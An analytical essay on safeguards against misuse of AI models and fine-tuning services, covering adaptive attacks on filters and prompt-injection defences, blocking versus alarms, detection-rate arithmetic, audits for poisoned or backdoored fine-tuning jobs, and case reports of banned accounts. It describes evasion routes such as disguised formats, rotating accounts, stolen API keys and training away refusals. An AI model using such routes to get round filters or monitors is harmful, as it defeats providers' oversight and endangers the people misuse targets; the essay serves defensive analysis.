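Like the cryptographic theorems about testing, these results show only that some model defeats every filter of a certain kind, so they don't predict how often a deployed filter will fail and give no error rate to compare with those in the experiments. The main theorem also doesn't cover probes that read the model's internal activations. If a model had to unlock a hidden request before obeying it, the unlocked request would probably affect its activations, where a probe might detect it.

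Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the model in their main proof is contrived, but argue that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often turned into real ones. They cite a flaw that looked artificial until a thief used it in 2016 to steal over $60 million from programs on the Ethereum blockchain. Such cases are a good reason not to promise that a filter is secure.

### Fixed attacks and adaptive attackers

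A test with a fixed list of attacks measures the average miss rate on that list. An adaptive attacker tries something, sees whether the filter blocks it, and keeps whatever works, rather than choosing from the list at random. Even an attacker who doesn't adapt has a 91% chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts against a filter that misses 2.4% of attacks, and one who learns from each failure should need fewer attempts to reach the same odds.

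Kramár and colleagues' main probe missed 2.4% of attacks built with publicly known methods, but 42% of attacks that another Gemini model had rewritten as stories. They call the second set "adaptive red teaming", but it is a fixed test by the definition in *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), because the model wrote each attack once without seeing how the target responded. The miss rate therefore rose this much before anyone had adapted to the probe. Kramár and colleagues say that their methods don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

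Research on prompt injection, in which hostile instructions hidden in a document or web page take over an AI agent, has found a similar gap. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), the defences that did best against fixed attacks failed up to 50% of the time once attackers could revise their attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that defences with near-zero failure rates on public benchmarks are often among the easiest to break with new attacks. Doing badly on a fixed test is therefore a good reason to reject a filter, but doing well is not evidence that the filter will withstand someone who adapts to it.

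Adaptive tests also have limits, since they show only what people with a given skill, budget and time failed to do. Testers found one high-risk vulnerability in Anthropic's newest design in an estimated 1,736 hours of work, which is much more informative than a score on a fixed list. But an attacker with more time or better tools may still succeed, as the outside experts did against the previous design.

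An adaptive test for a fine-tuning service would have to let attackers train models as well as write prompts. They would get a limited number of training jobs, see which jobs, prompts and replies the provider blocked, and change their data before trying again. The published tests of CIFR's probes and BEAT didn't do this, so the high detection rates they reported apply to customers who haven't yet adapted.

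## Detecting misuse and preventing harm

A filter that recognises a harmful reply only after the user has read it detects the harm but does not prevent it. Whether this objection applies to other monitoring depends on whether the provider waits for a check's result before acting. With a blocking check, the provider waits before training the model, releasing it or delivering the reply, whereas with an alarm it goes ahead and learns of any problem afterwards.

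The same classifier can serve as a blocking check or an alarm. OpenAI's moderation tool, for example, is a blocking check if the developer holds each reply until its score arrives, and an alarm if the reply is sent first.

| Stage | Check | What the provider can still stop |
|---|---|---|
| Upload | Screening or audit of the training file | Training |
| End of training | Challenge prompts, elicited tests | Release of the model |
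| Prompt arrives | Prompt filter | The whole reply |
| Model is writing | Reply filter or activation probe | The rest of the reply |
| Reply delivered | Later scoring, monitoring of the account | Further replies |
| User acts on the reply | Investigation, warnings to other companies or the police | Sometimes the harm itself |

An alarm does not prevent harm from the reply that sets it off, but blocking a release or a reply does. When Microsoft refuses to deploy a fine-tuned model, nobody can use that model to do harm. However, a blocking check cannot prevent harm from a model or reply that it fails to flag.

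An alarm can also prevent harm if the user needs time to act on the reply. In 2025 OpenAI found someone using ChatGPT to improve malware, which the company named ScopeCreep, and partners took down the public code repository distributing it. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, the quick response may have limited the damage.

### How many harmful replies get through

Suppose a filter flags each harmful reply independently with probability r, and the provider closes the account at the first flag. The chance that the first flag comes on the nth harmful reply is

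(1 − r)^(n−1) · r

and the average value of n is 1/r. If flags come after delivery, the customer receives all of these replies. If the provider blocks the flagged reply, the customer receives one fewer:

1/r − 1 = (1 − r)/r

| Chance of a flag per harmful reply (r) | Delivered on average with an alarm | Delivered on average with blocking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 19 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 999 |

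Blocking stops exactly one reply per account. This halves the total when r is 0.5 but makes little difference when r is 0.05, where nearly all the protection comes from closing the account. If an adaptive attacker finds a format the filter can't read, r falls close to zero, and neither blocking replies nor closing accounts helps much.

A filter's average detection rate can hide this problem. Suppose r is 0.95 for half of attackers and 0.05 for the other half, who have found a disguise. The average r is 0.5, but attackers receive an average of 10.5 replies by the first alarm, not the 2 that an r of 0.5 would imply, because those with the disguise receive an average of 20 each.

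Attackers can also use several accounts. With 50 accounts and an r of 0.05, they would receive an average of 1,000 harmful replies with an alarm and 950 with blocking. According to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Bans ChatGPT Accounts* (2025), the person behind ScopeCreep signed up with temporary email addresses, used each account for one conversation that made one small improvement to the malware, and then abandoned it. Closing an abandoned account achieves nothing, but a blocking check would still stop a share r of the replies.

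A fine-tuning customer can't switch accounts as easily, because the tuned model stays with the old account. They have to train another model and get it past the provider's tests again. The ten-example attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo showed that training can be too cheap to deter them, but each new job gives the provider another chance to stop the model before release.

The calculation also assumes that the provider acts at once. If the customer sends λ harmful requests a day and the provider takes d days to close the account after a flag, the customer receives another λd replies. In the largest campaign to copy Claude's abilities that Anthropic has measured, more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts sent nearly 3 million requests on the busiest day, or about 850 per account. At that rate, an account would receive 20 replies in 34 minutes, so waiting a day for a person to review the flag would matter far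 more than whether r was 0.05 or 0.5.

### Harms that need one reply and harms that need many

Some harms need only one reply, such as a piece of dangerous advice to someone who is ill, while others, such as a long software project, may need hundreds. If a harm needs k replies from one account and each is flagged with probability r, the chance of obtaining them all is (1 − r)^k with blocking and (1 − r)^(k−1) with an alarm, because an alarm lets the last reply reach the user even if it is flagged.

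| Replies needed | r = 0.05, alarm | r = 0.05, blocking | r = 0.5, alarm | r = 0.5, blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 95% | 100% | 50% |
| 10 | 63% | 60% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| 50 | 8.1% | 7.7% | almost 0% | almost 0% |

An alarm therefore cannot prevent a harm that needs only one reply, but it is almost as effective as blocking when the harm needs 50 replies. It becomes less effective if the attacker can continue the work from a new account, as the ScopeCreep developer did.

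A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes two kinds of safety case for misuse. A developer can argue either that the model isn't capable of causing the harm or that safeguards stop people from using it to do so.

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, work through the second kind for a hypothetical AI assistant and include the developer's response time. They consider novices with less than $30,000 who spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. Safeguards work by making the project take longer, so that more people give up. If a novice makes Q requests a day and needs E(n) days to get n of them past the safeguards, then

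P_safe(n/Q + E(n)) = P_open(n/Q)

where P_open(t) and P_safe(t) are the chances of success after t days without and with safeguards. For example, a project of 200 requests at 10 a day takes 20 days without safeguards. If each request takes half a day to get past them, the same chance of success takes 120 days.

To estimate E(n), paid testers try to get past the safeguards. The developer doesn't ban them during the test, but tells them when it would have and adds time to their score. A separate team measures how long it takes to get round the identity checks and open a new account.

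Clymer and colleagues also simulate a sudden failure in which someone publishes a method that defeats every safeguard. In their example, the risk takes three months to cross the acceptable limit, so a developer that can fix the problem or restrict access within one month acts in time. They chose the one-month figure arbitrarily and call their simulation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They say the argument is hard to make for harms that need few requests, and they leave fast-moving harms as an open problem.

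A fine-tuning service would need a different version of this safety case. A customer who trains away a model's refusals does most of the work of evading them once, rather than for every request. If the training took five days and no filter caught the replies, the 200-request project would take 25 days instead of 120. Clymer and colleagues also treat poisoned training data as implausible, because they see no reason why anyone able to poison the assistant would want to help novices develop pathogens. But in a fine-tuning service, the customer who wants that help also writes the training data.

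### Too few malicious jobs

A provider can avoid late alarms by stopping malicious models before release, but false positives would also stop many harmless ones. Suppose that 10 of 100,000 fine-tuning jobs are malicious, and the provider uses the auditing agent that detected the attack in 56.2% of audits of malicious jobs, at a 1% false positive rate. It would catch about 6 of the 10 and wrongly flag about 1,000 of the 99,990 harmless jobs, so only about one flag in 180 would be correct.

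Blocking every flagged job would deny about 1,000 honest customers their models to stop six malicious ones. For half of the flags to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to about one in 18,000. To show with 95% confidence that the rate was that low, the provider would need to audit more than 53,000 independent harmless jobs without a false alarm.

Running a second audit on the flagged jobs helps if its mistakes are independent of the first audit's. At the same error rates, it would reduce the number of harmless jobs flagged from 1,000 to 10, but also the number of malicious jobs caught from about 6 to 3. In practice, both audits would probably wrongly flag the same unusual but harmless files.

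A person could instead review each flagged job. At half an hour per job, 1,000 jobs would take 500 hours, or about three months of one person's work, which a large company can afford. The provider can withhold only the flagged models until they are reviewed, so an uncertain alarm can block a model's release without automatically rejecting the customer. Fine-tuning customers already wait for training to finish, so a further wait for 1% of them seems acceptable.

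Malicious customers whose models are caught can try again. If each attempt has an independent 56.2% chance of being caught, a customer who makes three attempts has an 82% chance of getting at least one model through. Providers therefore need to link new fine-tuning jobs to earlier ones that were caught, including those from other accounts.

Filtering replies adds some protection when the audit misses a model. If r were 0.05 and flags came after delivery, 10 malicious models would deliver an average of about 200 harmful replies without the audit and about 88 with it. The true figure with the audit would probably be higher, because a customer whose data fools the audit may also have taught the model to write replies that fool the filter.

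### What happened before accounts were banned

AI companies' threat reports give some idea of how much harm occurs before a ban. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, and OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) covers two groups of ChatGPT accounts. Neither describes a case involving a customer's fine-tuned model. The reports are useful evidence about alarms and bans, but they don't show how common misuse is in fine-tuning services.

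Anthropic banned some users only after they had what they needed. A consultant used Claude to build a surveillance system for Mali's state intelligence service, designed to cover about 25 million SIM cards. The ban ended Claude's help with the design, but the system runs on the customer's own computers with a different model. Before its ban, a group in Yemen had test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and built simulation tools that work without Claude.

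Other operations moved too fast for a slow response to stop them. Criminals using Claude broke into a software company and stole data in bulk within hours. A studio in China used Claude to chat with at least 25,000 people in two weeks through fake dating-app profiles. The studio's instructions looked like ordinary role-play, and no single exchange revealed the deception, so a filter that checks one sample at a time would have had little evidence of misuse to detect.

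A harmful reply doesn't always lead to much harm, though. A French advertising agency published at least 8,913 articles on fake news sites, but Anthropic found little sign that real people engaged with most of them. OpenAI banned the two groups after they posted on X, where most of the posts it found also got little or no attention. These bans came after publication but probably before the operations had built an audience.

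Warnings of misuse may also come from outside the company. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) says that a lead from WhatsApp prompted the company to investigate a scam network in Cambodia. This suggests that OpenAI's own monitoring hadn't yet prompted an investigation, or at least hadn't linked the network's accounts.

The reports can't show what share of misuse the companies catch, because they contain only cases that somebody noticed. OpenAI disrupted and reported more than 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025, according to its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity in the year to March 2026, and says these were only some of its bans. Nobody can calculate r from these totals without knowing how many offenders went unnoticed. The companies also choose which cases to publish,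 and Anthropic says its examples are notable and novel rather than typical.

### Identity checks and restricted access

Identity checks make accounts harder to replace. When Anthropic sees signs of abuse, such as unauthorised resale, it can require users to verify who they are and ban those who fail. In the earlier calculation, an attacker limited to one account instead of 50 would receive one fiftieth as many harmful replies.

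These checks don't help much when an attacker uses someone else's account. One activist ran a month-long hacking campaign using only stolen API keys, the codes that identify a customer's software to the provider. The activist's requests were mixed in with those of the keys' real owners. If attackers stole the key to a company's fine-tuned model, they could also use any backdoor in it, and closing the account would cut off the innocent company.

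Investigators also need records. A platform serving virologists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude sent their requests through a service that kept no data, so investigators couldn't review the content later. A provider that promises to delete everything immediately can still block a reply, but it loses much of its ability to spot a pattern over weeks.

Restricting access lets providers check customers before they upload training data. Anthropic concludes that the only safe way to offer its most advanced biology capabilities is through programmes for trusted users. Providers could apply the same rule to fine-tuning, as Microsoft did when it opened GPT-5 fine-tuning only to approved customers. The burden would fall mainly on small companies and independent researchers with no institution to vouch for them, so restricting access makes more sense for powerful models and sensitive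 subjects than for routine uses such as a shop's chatbot.

### Deterrence and repair

Detection can prevent later harm even when it comes too late for the first victims. Suppose 50 people use the same method to get past a filter, each with one account, and each harmful reply has a 5% chance of being flagged (r = 0.05). If the provider only closes flagged accounts, the 50 people will receive about 1,000 harmful replies in total. If the provider can fix the filter for everyone immediately after the first flag, the expected total falls to 20. Real repairs take longer, but even a slow one can prevent much more harm than closing a single account.

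As part of its response to misuse, Anthropic studied the 832 banned accounts, then updated its classifiers to detect the most dangerous users and extended its activation probes to more warning signs. If it still had the training files, a fine-tuning provider could learn even more from a confirmed case by searching other customers' files for the same examples and testing their models with the same trigger.

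There is less evidence that detection deters people. The virology platform regained access within days of Anthropic's ban. Anthropic counted over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 in the campaign to copy Claude's abilities, which it attributes to Alibaba. When it closed the campaign's first group of accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second group. Well-funded organisations like these seem to accept bans as a normal part of doing business.

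Blocking had a clearer effect. Anthropic says that the Chinese company Zhipu tried to copy Claude Fable's hacking abilities, gave up because the safeguards spoiled the results, and switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model. Filters on Anthropic's stronger models limited a researcher working on bird flu to Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic judged to have given mainly clerical help.

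In both cases the misuse moved to another model instead of stopping. The move still prevents some harm if the other model is much weaker, but the benefit shrinks as unprotected models improve. The virology platform's developer built software to send more permissive models the requests that Claude would refuse.

### When customers download the weights

A filter on prompts or replies is a separate program that runs on the provider's servers, so it isn't included when a customer downloads a model's weights. A customer who runs the weights on their own computer can send any prompt without the provider seeing it, so r is zero for the provider, however good its filter was. The provider can't delete the customer's copy by closing their account, and can't repair a fault in it.

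Activation probes stop working for the same reason, unless the customer chooses to run them. Refusals remain after the download because they are trained into the weights, but the customer can remove them with more fine-tuning, and no provider will test the result.

Thinking Machines Lab, whose Tinker customers can download the weights they have trained, also relies on contract terms. Its *Model Acceptable Use Policy*, last updated in July 2026, covers the company's model weights and any modified versions. It forbids uses such as fraud, malicious code and weapons development, bans customers from removing built-in safety measures, and makes them responsible for what their own users do. Although these terms can't block a model's replies, they give an honest company a reason to install its own filter and give Thinking Machines grounds to act if it learns of a breach.

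When customers can download a model's weights, the provider can block a malicious model only before the download. A mistake at that point is more serious than in a hosted service, where the provider can withdraw the model later. That is a good reason to audit the training file and hold suspicious models for review before releasing the weights.

If the original model's weights are already public, the audit prevents less harm, because a malicious customer whose job fails it can rent computers and do the same training without a provider. The audit would still help an honest customer whose data somebody else has poisoned, because that customer wants to know about the backdoor.
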